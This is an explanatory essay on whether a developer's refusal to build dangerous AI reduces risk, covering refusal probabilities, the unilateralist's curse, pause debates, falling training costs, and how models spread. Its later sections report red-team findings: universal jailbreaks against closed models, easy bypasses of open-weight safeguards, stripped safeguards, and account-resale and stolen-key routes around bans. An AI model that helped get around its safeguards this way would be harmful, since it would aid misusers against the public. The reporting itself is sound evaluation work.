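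Whether a strategy needs cooperation from a majority or from everyone depends on how much harm one defector can do, and no policy can change that. Misuse of AI includes both kinds of case. If nine of ten developers refused to sell a system that could run romance scams, there might well be fewer scams, because the tenth developer would have limited capacity and would be easier to watch. But if the system could guide someone through making a pandemic virus, one developer selling it would be enough to cause a catastrophe.

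Yudkowsky has since become one of the best-known advocates of an international ban on building superhuman AI. He still believes that one defector would be enough to cause a disaster, but he no longer sees a safer alternative to a ban.

A simple calculation shows why unanimity is so hard to maintain. Suppose *n* actors could build a dangerous system, and each independently has a probability *p* of doing so in any year. The chance that all of them hold back for a year is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance that at least one builds it is

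1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

Over *t* years, the exponent becomes *nt*. With five actors and a *p* of 5%, the chance is 23% in one year and 92% over ten. Each actor is very likely to hold back in any given year, but all five have to hold back every year for ten years. Even if *p* were only 1%, the ten-year chance would be 39%.

The numbers are illustrative, since nobody knows the real *n* or *p*. They can still show what one refusal would change:

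| Assumption | Chance within one year | Chance within ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Five actors, 5% each | 23% | 92% |
| One refuses and the other four stay at 5% | 19% | 87% |
| One refuses and the other four fall to 2.5% | 10% | 64% |
| One refuses and the other four rise to 7% | 25% | 95% |
| Five actors, 1% each | 5% | 39% |

If one actor refuses and the others carry on as before, the ten-year chance falls by only five percentage points, and the average wait for the first system rises from 4.4 years to 5.4. A refusal would achieve more if there were fewer actors. With two, it would lower the ten-year chance from 64% to 40%. Falling costs make a single refusal less effective because they increase the number of actors.

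The third and fourth rows drop the assumption of independence. Real developers watch each other, hire each other's staff and read the same research. If a refusal persuades the others that the danger is real, its influence on them can do far more good than the removal of one builder. But the others might instead try to win the refuser's customers and hire its engineers, which could make things slightly worse. Much of the disagreement about refusing is about which reaction is more likely.

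The actors' chances may also depend on a factor none of them controls, such as whether current methods can produce the system at all. Suppose there is a 50% chance that they can't, and that if they can, each actor has a 10% chance per year of building it. Each actor's average chance is still 5% per year, but the chance that at least one builds it within ten years is about 50% instead of 92%. Using the formula to show that a technology is inevitable therefore assumes that the technology is possible.

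### Whether every possible technology gets built

In the formula, the chance approaches 100% as the years pass, however small *p* is. In *The Future of Humanity*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) proposes a similar idea about technology in general, which he calls the technological completion conjecture: unless scientific and technological development effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them.

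His claim allows that some research projects may fail. If people neglect one route to a capability, they may reach it by another. General progress in instruments and understanding can also make the neglected route so easy that "even a tiny effort" is enough. Funding decisions therefore affect when a capability arrives, but not whether it does.

Bostrom names two ways the conjecture could be false. Some capability might be physically possible but too difficult ever to develop. Or people might be able to develop a technology but never do so, even though research continues in other fields. A lasting ban would be an example of the second, so using the conjecture to prove that a ban would fail assumes the conclusion.

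A falling *p* can also keep the chance from approaching 100%. Suppose each of the five actors starts at 5%, but a growing taboo halves that figure every year. The chance that any of them ever builds the system is then only about 40%.

Even if the conjecture is true, it gives a developer little reason to build now. It doesn't predict when a capability will arrive, and one that arrives in 2027 may do more harm than it would in 2060, when defences may be better. Bostrom also says that obtaining a capability doesn't determine whether or how people will use it.

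### When well-meaning builders misjudge

The calculation so far does not explain why anyone would build a dangerous system. Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described how this could happen even if everyone involved wanted to do good, and named it the unilateralist's curse. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Unilateralist's curse* explains that it arises when each of many altruistic people can do something that is harmful on balance, but none of them knows that it is. The more people act on their own judgment, the more likely it is that one of them will go ahead. The entry's examples include the introduction of rabbits to Australia.

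Suppose releasing a certain AI model would have a value of −1 to the world, where anything below zero is harmful. Each developer estimates this value, with errors that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and releases the model if the estimate is above zero. A single developer releases it only if it overestimates the value by more than 1, which happens 16% of the time. With five developers who err independently, the chance that at least one releases the model is 1 − 0.84^5, or 58%. With twenty, it is 97%. The estimates are right on average, but whether the model is released depends on the most optimistic one.

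AI companies also stand to profit from building, which could bias their estimates. If this bias raised every estimate by half a point, the chance that at least one of five developers builds would rise from 58% to 84%.

The entry suggests that people in this position should talk to each other before acting, decide as a group, or defer to others. In the example, the five developers would release the model only about 3% of the time if they took a majority vote, and about 1% if they averaged their estimates. The improvement depends on the developers making different mistakes. If they all relied on the same flawed safety test, a vote would only repeat its error.

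Giving every developer a veto would be a poor remedy, because the curse would then work in reverse, with the most pessimistic developer deciding for everyone. If a model had a value of +1 and any of the five could block it, at least one would wrongly do so 58% of the time.

None of these remedies works on malicious actors, who may build a system even when they understand the harm it will do. Better information could stop a well-meaning developer, but it might make a malicious one more eager. An intelligence service that wants to track dissidents, for example, may want the system because of the harm. A company may also know that its product is bad for the world as a whole and sell it anyway, because other people bear most of the harm.

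### "If we don't build it, someone worse will"

Some developers accept that others will build dangerous AI and conclude that they should build it first. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, holds a version of this view. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that its benefits are great, and that he believes developers can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He also wants the whole industry to slow down, and in an earlier essay he proposed a three-step plan for building AI more carefully.

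The argument about authoritarian states counts against a pause that only democracies keep, but not against one that China keeps too. The benefits of AI count against any pause, though a short one would only delay them. The belief that AI can be built safely is a reason to think a pause is unnecessary. Much of the case against a pause depends on this belief, because a careful builder who can't make the system safe does little good by being first.

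Amodei also argues that a careful company improves the others, an effect he calls the "Race to the Top". When a candidate joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He reports that after a few candidates do this, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He acknowledges that this works best for the leading company, and that leading speeds up the whole field.

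In a comment on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), RogerDearnaley put numbers on the "someone worse" argument. A company that thinks things have about an 80% chance of going well if it builds AI quickly, but only 60% if a rival does, should expect stopping alone to make things worse.

The numbers support that conclusion only if a rival is likely enough to build the system. Let *q* be the probability that someone else builds it after the company refuses, and count a world without the system as a good outcome. If the company refuses, the probability of a good outcome is then 1 − 0.4*q*. This equals 80% when *q* is one half, so the company should refuse if *q* is below one half. More would object to counting a world without the system as good, and if we account for the benefits that world forgoes, *q* would have to be lower still to justify refusing.

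The comparison also assumes that a company that joins the race will win it. Suppose a rival is certain to build the system if the company stays out, with a 60% chance of a good outcome. If the company joins, it has only a 25% chance of finishing first, and the added competition makes its rivals hurry, which lowers their chance of a good outcome to 50%. Even if the company's own system would have an 80% chance of a good outcome, joining gives a 57.5% chance overall, compared with 60% for staying out. Refusing can therefore be the better choice even when someone else will certainly build the system.

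The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes a similar criticism of Anthropic in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026). He argues that by racing to build superintelligence, the company leads others both to race and to copy its safety practices. He considers those practices "woefully inadequate", so he sees this as a bad trade. He also points out that Anthropic could influence other companies from second place, which Amodei partly concedes.

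Another reason to distrust the argument is that every developer can use it. If five companies each believe they would be the safest builder, at least four of them are wrong, but all five will build. This is the unilateralist's curse again, with each company estimating its own trustworthiness. An outsider should give the argument little weight unless the company making it can point to something its rivals don't do.

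Developers may also keep building after their reason for doing so has disappeared. Joy recalls that the Manhattan Project physicists set out to build an atomic bomb because they feared Hitler would get one. After Germany surrendered, some of them suggested stopping, but Robert Oppenheimer argued for continuing, and the first test took place about two months later. Joy thinks the project most likely continued because of momentum. A developer that builds only because of a rival should therefore say in advance what evidence about the rival would make it stop.

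### The case for refusing or slowing down anyway

Katja Grace, a researcher on the future of AI, discusses objections to slowing down in AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI*. One is that slowing down is futile because people would only die a few years later. Another is that it would require convincing an enormous number of people of the danger, including AI professors who don't believe in it. Some people even think fast progress is safer, for example because safety research may be most useful just before a dangerous system arrives.

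Grace replies that people too often treat a perfect worldwide agreement and an all-out race as the only options. Researchers can choose other projects, companies can wait, and governments can regulate. Each of these may slow progress without stopping it. She also questions whether developers are in an arms race at all. The winner of an arms race gains something, but nobody has a selfish reason to finish first if the system is likely to destroy its builder too.

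Her point about selfish reasons is strongest for loss of control. It is weaker for misuse, because a government that wants to spy on its citizens or a company that wants to sell to scammers may gain a great deal from winning. But the claim that refusal is futile is also weaker for misuse. A delay of a few years could give software owners time to repair many of the flaws that attackers would use, and it would prevent the harm that misuse would have caused in those years.

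The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, disagrees with Amodei more directly. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) argues that the United States should pause AI research and development as soon as possible, then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. The pause is meant to buy time and show China that the United States is serious. If the talks fail and China's leaders seem determined to race regardless, Lifland argues, the United States should resume, but as slowly as it can without losing.

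Lifland therefore accepts that "others will build it" can be a reason to build, but he wants to find out first whether they will. Amodei treats it as settled that a pause can't work. The main risk in Lifland's plan is that the talks could use up the American lead, which Amodei puts at rarely more than 6 to 12 months. But Lifland thinks making the risk from AI very small would take many years of slowing down. If he is right, the lead is too short anyway, and an agreement with China is probably necessary.

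Neither of them expects much from one company acting alone. A report summarised by Fudan University takes the same view and proposes that frontier laboratories in several countries pause together, subject to verification, because a laboratory that paused alone would fall behind without making the world safer.

That conclusion leaves out how a refusal could change other people's beliefs. A company that gives up billions of dollars because it thinks its product is too dangerous provides more convincing evidence of the danger than one that publishes a warning and keeps selling. Engineers elsewhere and governments might then take the danger more seriously, though there is little direct evidence of how strong this effect would be. Amodei's experience with job candidates suggests that companies copy one another, but the practices they copied let them stay in business. A company that stopped building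 would also lose some of the influence he describes, because it would no longer compete for the same people.

Some people would refuse even if refusing didn't change what anyone else did. In a well-known example from 1973, the philosopher Bernard Williams described George, a chemist who needs work and is offered a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but if he turns the job down, it will go to someone who will pursue the research with more zeal. If only the consequences count, George should apparently take it. Williams thought this reasoning overlooked an important point, that George is responsible for his own actions in a way that he isn't for other people's.

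Ordinary morality partly agrees with Williams. A getaway driver can't excuse himself by saying that the robbers had another driver waiting. But the objection from complicity gives a reason not to take part without showing that refusing prevents harm. It also applies less clearly to dual-use work, since an AI developer's system will help many people besides the few who misuse it.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

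In November 2026, Anthropic held back slightly, and Lifland estimated the effect. According to Amodei's announcement, which StanislavKrym quotes, the company delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks, until January. Anthropic wanted time to make the model's weights harder to steal and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as intended. Amodei says no incident prompted the decision. He calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

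Anthropic may have lost a good part of its lead through the delay, but the delay probably gave the world very little extra time. Lifland reports that in the AI Futures Project's model, the six-week delay postpones the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Anthropic continued its other research in the meantime, so much of the progress would happen anyway. Lifland thinks the estimate is slightly too low.

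A shorter restriction can have a larger effect if it applies repeatedly. Anthropic has also agreed, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help develop more capable ones. According to Lifland, continuing this wait as AI took over more of the research would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. If every company had to wait 60 to 90 days, as Amodei proposes, the delay would be about two months for AI research and three and a half to five months for white-collar work.

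Outsiders cannot easily tell how much Anthropic gave up. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had just finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. Rivals who suspect this have little reason to follow its example. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, had raised the same problem about earlier slowdowns, telling Fortune (2026) that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of ad hoc decisions. He added that companies must use the extra time to build serious preventive controls.

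The delay looks more worthwhile than the estimate of two to three days suggests, given what Anthropic planned to do with the time. If the company makes its weights harder to steal, other people are less likely to get a dangerous system without building it, whether or not any rival slows down.

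## How building a dangerous system gets cheaper

More developers could build a dangerous system as training gets cheaper, and the cost of some training has fallen very quickly. Training a program to recognise what is in photographs with 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and only $5 by 2021. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 took at least $4.6 million of compute to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price.

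### From money to performance

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, give these examples and explain them with a model that has two steps. First, a developer's money buys compute. How much it buys depends on hardware price-performance, the number of operations a chip performs per dollar. Then the compute buys performance, such as accuracy at predicting text, and how much it buys depends on the algorithms. In symbols,

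*p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*))

where *i* is the money spent on training compute, *f*ₕ converts money into operations, and *f*ₐ converts operations into performance *p*.

From 2006 to 2021, the AI chip performance a dollar could buy doubled about every two years. Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar* puts the growth rate from 2023 to 2025 at 49% a year, or a doubling every 1.7 years. Researchers also keep finding ways to get the same performance from an AI system with fewer operations.

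Over time, these improvements lower the cost of reaching a given level of performance, so more people can afford to train a model that reaches it (the access effect). They also increase the performance that a given budget buys (the performance effect). The richest developers therefore keep moving ahead while others reach levels those developers have already passed.

Suppose that training a system with some dangerous capability costs $1 billion today. If hardware price-performance doubles every two years, it improves by a factor of about 1.41 each year. If algorithmic progress also cuts the compute needed to a third each year, the cost falls by a factor of 1.41 × 3, or about 4.2, each year. After *t* years, the cost is

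$1 billion / 4.2^*t*

which reaches $1 million in about 4.8 years. If algorithmic progress is 10 times a year instead of 3, it takes about 2.6 years. Only a few companies and governments can spend $1 billion on one model, but thousands of companies and some criminal groups could spend $1 million.

The performance effect is just as large. After those 4.8 years, $1 billion would buy what would have cost $1 trillion at the start.

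The example leaves out salaries, data and failed experiments, which can be very expensive. It also assumes the cost keeps falling at the same rate. A human-level system must need some minimum amount of compute, but nobody knows how much.

### Why estimates of algorithmic progress differ so much

Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At the fastest of these rates, the cost in the example would fall to $1 million in about 19 months. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies how governments could halt dangerous AI development.

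Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, arrived at the figure of 3. They collected data on how well about 230 models from 2012 to 2023 predicted standard texts, and started from a known formula for a model's prediction error *L*:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^*α* + *B*/*D*^*β*

Here *N* is the number of weights, *D* is the amount of training text, and the other letters are constants. Ho and colleagues then treat newer models as if they had more weights and more training text than they do, by a factor that grows each year. The growth rate that best fits the data implies that the compute needed for a given error halves about every eight months (95% confidence interval: 5 to 14 months), which is a nearly threefold fall each year.

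Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, used a simpler method on models from 2023 to 2025. For each of several scores on an index of ten benchmarks, Scher found the models that had reached that score with less training compute than any earlier model, and fitted a line to them. By these estimates, the training compute needed to reach a given score fell by a factor of about 60 a year on a weighted average across the lines, with a median of 16.

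The average depends heavily on a few models. One of the lines showed the compute needed to reach a particular score falling about 30,000-fold a year, partly because Grok 3, the first model to reach it, used a huge amount of compute, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later with much less. When a reader objected, Scher removed Grok 3 and another compute-heavy model, and the average dropped to 44-fold a year while the median stayed at 16-fold. Scher's overall estimate is 20-fold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2-fold and 200-fold.

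Much of the gap between 3 and 60 arises because the studies measured different things. Ho and colleagues looked only at pretraining, whereas Scher used the scores of finished models, which also reflect later training. Some of that training teaches a model to reason at length before it answers. By one estimate, this improved early reasoning models as much as ten times the pretraining compute would have, although it made them more expensive to run.

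Scher also measured how quickly developers match a level of ability that someone else has already reached. They can do this partly by distilling an existing model into a smaller one. For example, DistilBERT kept 97% of the abilities of the language model BERT but took only 3% of the compute to train. The 3% excludes the compute used to train BERT, so this saving is available only after someone has trained the larger model.

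Even studies of the same thing can disagree widely, because developers rarely publish how much compute they used. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives a central estimate of 6 times a year, but its estimates range from 1 to 50 depending on which family of models is used to relate compute to ability. Ho and colleagues assumed that all developers had equally good algorithms at any given time, which the researcher Parker Whitfill has argued could make their estimate as much as nine times too fast. Scher's method could also exaggerate progress, because developers increasingly tune their models to do well on benchmarks.

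Anson Ho, who worked on the 2024 study, reviews the evidence in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026). His best guess is now tenfold a year, including later training, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and 50-fold. He calls the evidence "pretty shoddy", but thinks a rate of severalfold a year is likely because different methods all point to it.

A small experiment found much slower progress. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, combined published training recipes from 2019 to 2025 with public collections of text from the same years, and trained small models on the combinations. Over the six years, better data made training 12 times as efficient and better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. Together, they made training 1.57 times as efficient each year. Patel and Han used less than a millionth of a frontier developer's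 compute and left out later training and text written by AI, so they probably missed large gains. But their rate may be closer to what a small builder could achieve with public methods alone.

The table shows how long the cost in the example would take to fall at each rate, assuming hardware price-performance still doubles every two years.

| Algorithmic progress per year | $1 billion to $100 million | $1 billion to $1 million |
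|---|---|---|
| None | 6.6 years | 20 years |
| 1.57 times | 2.9 years | 8.7 years |
| 3 times | 1.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 10 times | 0.9 years | 2.6 years |
| 60 times | 0.5 years | 1.6 years |

### Distributed training and new methods

Developers have usually trained each large model in a single data centre. The chips there split the data, and each calculates how to adjust the model's weights. They have to share these adjustments several times a second, as Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* explains. Sharing them that often is much harder if the chips are far apart.

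In distributed training, several sites each train their own copy of a model and combine their results only periodically, so they need to communicate much less. Google DeepMind (2026) reports that one such system, Decoupled DiLoCo, trained a model across separate facilities more than 20 times faster than conventional synchronization methods. The system can run over connections with ordinary internet speeds, so it can use spare chips wherever they are.

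Spreading training across several sites reduces the size of the largest cluster, though not the total compute needed. In an example from *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a model that required 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips in 2022 would require only about 1,000 two years later if algorithms improved threefold each year. If a developer could then divide the training evenly among ten sites, each would need about 100 chips, and a site of that size is much easier to hide than a large data centre.

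A group of volunteers or criminals would still have to find enough chips. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* concludes that decentralised training is technically possible at the scale of frontier models and is growing about 20-fold a year, but that decentralised developers are unlikely to match frontier developers' compute this decade. The largest companies can also use the same methods. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* sketches a single 10-gigawatt training run spread over a dozen sites, which would draw several times the power of the largest aluminium smelters.

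A rule against distributed training would also sacrifice its benefits. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, point out that distributed training could let people train on private data without handing it over and keep a few companies from controlling all of AI.

A new method could reduce the compute needed much more suddenly. The best precedent is the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which replaced an older design called the LSTM after 2017. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues estimate in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) that the transformer was about 77 times as efficient as the LSTM at the amounts of compute developers used in 2017. Another jump of that size would cut the cost in the example from $1 billion to $13 million at once, but nobody can predict when or whether one will come.

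Developers can also make a model more capable by letting it work longer on each problem. This moves some of the cost from training to use, so a group that can only afford to train a weaker model might compensate by running it longer. Barnett notes that the group may still need a large cluster if reaching a dangerous level this way takes a lot of compute.

### Whether costs would keep falling if the largest developers stopped

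All of these estimates come from years in which the largest developers kept spending more. If those developers refused to build a dangerous system, others could not train their own models on its outputs. They could still train on the outputs of existing, weaker models, but Scher's estimates probably overstate how quickly costs would fall for a system that nobody has built.

A halt might also slow the discovery of better algorithms. Gundlach and colleagues trained small transformers and LSTMs with varying amounts of compute, and found that the transformer's advantage grew with scale. The transformer needed about 1/8 of the LSTM's compute to reach a low level of performance, but only about 1/29 to reach a higher one. They extrapolated this trend to 2023 levels of compute and added estimates for other improvements. In the resulting estimate, the switch to transformers and a better balance between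 model size and the amount of data accounted for 88% of the gains (on a logarithmic scale).

If they are right, much of the apparent steady supply of new ideas came from using a few old ideas at larger scales, and developers with little compute would have gained far less. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at the smallest scales, algorithms may have improved only about 20-fold in a decade, less than the 32-fold improvement they expect from hardware. The steady fall in the example would then be too optimistic for someone with $1 million, because algorithmic gains would shrink as compute fell.

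An important weakness of this evidence is that, as Ho points out, the experiments were tiny and the extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude. The study also didn't test better data or later training, which may depend less on scale.

An earlier study, *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025), suggests that much of the research could continue without large computers. Barnett estimated the compute behind 36 improvements used by the developers of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading open-weight models. About half would have been possible with only eight H100 chips, or with no more compute than it took to train GPT-2, a language model from 2019. However, Barnett counted only published experiments, which leaves out failed attempts and the secret work of companies such as OpenAI. The compute behind the more demanding improvements was also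 growing about 2.5-fold a year.

The two findings are compatible. The inventors of the transformer trained all their models on one machine with eight chips, but most of the design's advantage appeared only when others trained much larger models. A small laboratory can therefore invent an important method without being able to tell that it is important. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, Josephson reports a similar result from a University of Chicago team: the improvements that help most at large scale also take the most compute to find and confirm.

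Stopping would also deprive other developers of less than it once would have, because the leading developers already share little. OpenAI described GPT-2's design, data and methods in detail but published almost nothing about GPT-4 four years later. Other developers have learned to make their own improvements. Barnett listed 17 improvements used in DeepSeek-V3, five of which DeepSeek had developed itself. That share may be overstated, because companies tend to cite their own work.

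The effect on hardware is harder to predict. Chipmakers would lose some of their best customers and have less money for new designs, but others might get a low price on the chips those customers no longer needed. Methods that are already public would stay public, and Barnett considers algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse.

Costs would therefore probably keep falling, but more slowly. The table gives rough estimates of the delay this could cause. Suppose the only developer that can spend $1 billion refuses to build the system, and the next richest can spend $100 million. If algorithms keep improving threefold a year, the second developer can afford the system 1.6 years later. If the refusal also slows progress to 1.57 times a year, the delay is 2.9 years. A rich developer's refusal can therefore cause a longer delay than just removing one builder would, but only if that developer's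 work was helping the others.

### What keeps other builders behind

As long as the largest developers keep building, the performance effect helps them stay ahead. They also keep raising their budgets. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. A developer with a fixed budget gets only about 1.5 times as much compute each year from cheaper chips, so the frontier developers' lead over it in compute more than triples each year.

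Pilz and colleagues therefore expect the largest developers to encounter most dangerous capabilities first. This gives them a chance to test for the danger, warn governments and prepare defences before many others can build the same thing. If the careful ones refuse to build, they lose this chance, and the first developer to reach the capability may be one that doesn't look for the danger or doesn't report it.

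But models that trail the leaders can still be dangerous. One that can help someone design a pandemic virus will still be able to when the leading models are far better. Some dangerous abilities may not even require a large general model. Pilz and colleagues point out that AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a thousandth of the compute of GPT-3. Similar tools could help people design biological weapons, so a small developer could build one before any large company did.

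Data is another obstacle. OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on it, including on practice tasks for their models, and cheaper chips don't reduce that cost. Public text is also limited, and Patel and Han note that most of the collections they tested were drawn from the same archive of web pages. Developers can partly get around this through distillation, as long as stronger models are available to copy from. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that data shortages would slow even very rapid AI progress but probably not stop it.

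Few people have the skill to build such a system. Keeping thousands of chips running together for weeks is a difficult engineering problem, and Barnett thinks fairly few researchers could meaningfully advance the frontier. Repeating what others have done takes less skill, especially if the method is public. AI systems that could do the research would further reduce the need for skilled people, since a group with enough chips could use copies of a model in place of researchers it couldn't hire.

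## How a finished system spreads beyond its maker

Most people who want to misuse AI will never train a model, however cheap training becomes, because they can use someone else's. They can pay for access to it, download its weights if the developer has published them, or steal the weights if it hasn't. A rival company can also train its own model on the finished model's answers, a technique called distillation. The developer can later close some of these routes, but not all.

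### Why running a model takes so little

A frontier model may take 10,000 or even 100,000 chips to train, but Barnett points out that a cluster of only a few chips can run the finished model. Training needs more chips because it processes much more text. By a common approximation, training a model that uses *N* weights per token on *D* tokens of text takes about 6*ND* operations, while processing one token with the finished model takes about 2*N*. Training therefore takes about as much compute as running the model for 3*D* tokens.

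Training a model on 15 trillion tokens takes about as much computation as running it on 45 trillion. An agent that processes 100 million tokens, enough for a long attempt to break into a company's network, uses about 1/450,000 as much computation as the training did. This estimate leaves out later training, which would widen the gap.

A user mainly needs enough chips to hold the weights in memory. Barnett estimates that the leading open-weight models take up about 1 terabyte, though they vary a lot. The Chinese model GLM-5.3 has 320 billion weights, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. At one byte per weight, three of Nvidia's H200 chips could hold it, with some room for the text it is working on. Shen (2026), in *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*, reports that Kimi K3, another Chinese model, has 2.8 trillion weights. It would need at least 20 such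 chips. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported in 2025 that even models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the frontier within a year or less.

A 1-terabyte file fits on a drive the size of a phone and could be copied over a 1-gigabit-per-second internet connection in just over two hours.

A small group with few chips can steal or download a model and get all of its expertise, but it can run only a few copies at a time, which limits how much work the model can do for them. Running thousands of copies at once would take a data centre or a large cloud bill, and either is easier to notice.

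### Paid access

A paying customer gets the model's answers but not its weights, and the price is low. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) lists that model at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, half the price of Claude Opus 5.5. Paid access is the easiest route to shut because the developer can close accounts. But the developer can't take back what a customer has already made, as Anthropic found when it banned the consultant who had built Mali's surveillance platform.

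Closing an account also achieves little if the person behind it can get another. Anthropic describes middlemen who open thousands of accounts with false identities and stolen cards, then resell access to people in countries where it doesn't offer Claude. The request for a grant application on poxviruses came through one such account, which served more than a dozen unrelated customers. In another case, suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters stole a victim's API keys, the passwords that let a company's software use a paid model. They used one key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Anthropic now sometimes requires users to verify their identity when it sees signs of resale.

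The safeguards on paid models are also imperfect. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Far.ai, a nonprofit, tested Grok 4.5 from xAI and Gemini 3.1 Pro from Google and discovered hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which are ways of wording requests that reliably get past a model's refusals. But xAI and Google can fix these weaknesses for every user at once, because every request goes through servers they control.

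### Published weights

Published weights cost nothing to download, and the developer can't withdraw the copies if it later discovers a danger.

GLM-5.3 shows how much a developer can do before releasing a model's weights. In August 2026 its maker, Z.ai, warned that the model was very good at finding and exploiting security flaws. The company held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It then published the weights under the MIT licence, which lets people use, alter and redistribute the model for almost any purpose.

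Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same techniques never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, which developed GLM-5.3, and gains from the comparison. But two organisations that don't compete with Z.ai had already found weaknesses in the previous version, GLM-5.2.

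According to The Next Web, GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks that the safety nonprofit SaferAI set it in offensive cybersecurity and dual-use biology. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the cybersecurity test on it.

The other was the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), whose results were more mixed. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that the model refused most of 30 requests with an openly malicious purpose, but none of ten tasks that involved building a working attack on a known flaw without any stated bad purpose. Its safeguards therefore seem to depend on users admitting their intent. The model also answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models CAISI tested.

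Refusal rates matter less for open-weight models than for closed ones because, as CAISI notes, people who run their own copy can remove the safeguards. CAISI's tests therefore show only the minimum help a misuser could get from the model.

### How far open-weight models lag behind

Nobody can reverse the release of a model's weights, so the time before a release is valuable. Until an open model matches a new ability, only the developers of closed models can provide it, and they can restrict who gets it. Defenders can use that time to prepare.

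In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones in cybersecurity. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with earlier closed models that performed about as well, and counts the months between their release dates.

The first set of tests had 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or working out what a piece of compiled software does. Eighteen were suitable for a technical person with little security experience, 25 for someone with one to three years of it, 19 for someone with three to ten years, and eight for an expert with more than ten. Each model had five attempts at each task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 did about as well at all four levels of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex,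 which had come out four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

AISI also tested the models on simulated company networks. Its main example has about 20 machines and requires 32 steps in sequence, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. On average, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which is nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is seven months older and was not at the frontier even when it was new.

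AISI estimated an overall lag of four to seven months. Its internal tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025 had found a lag of six to ten months.

The open-weight models were also much cheaper to use. A full run on a simulated network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On narrow tasks that both models in a pair always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 compared with $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. These figures use the developers' advertised prices. AISI ran the open-weight models through other providers, so its own costs may have differed.

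The simulated networks had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so success on them doesn't show that a model could break into a well-protected company. AISI had fewer networks than narrow tasks, and it treats the network comparison as weaker evidence. It also couldn't tell whether a model that stalled lacked the security skill for the next step or had lost track of a long task. AISI made no special effort to improve the open-weight models' performance, so it probably underestimated them slightly. It tested only cybersecurity, so the result isn't evidence about biology.

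AISI also warned that it couldn't predict from its figures whether open-weight models would repeat the large jump that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. Open-weight models had done so by the end of the year. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out in November, matched Claude Mythos 5, a closed model from June, on three new and better-protected networks. Neither model completed the hardest network. AISI concluded that the gap between open-weight and closed models had broadly held.

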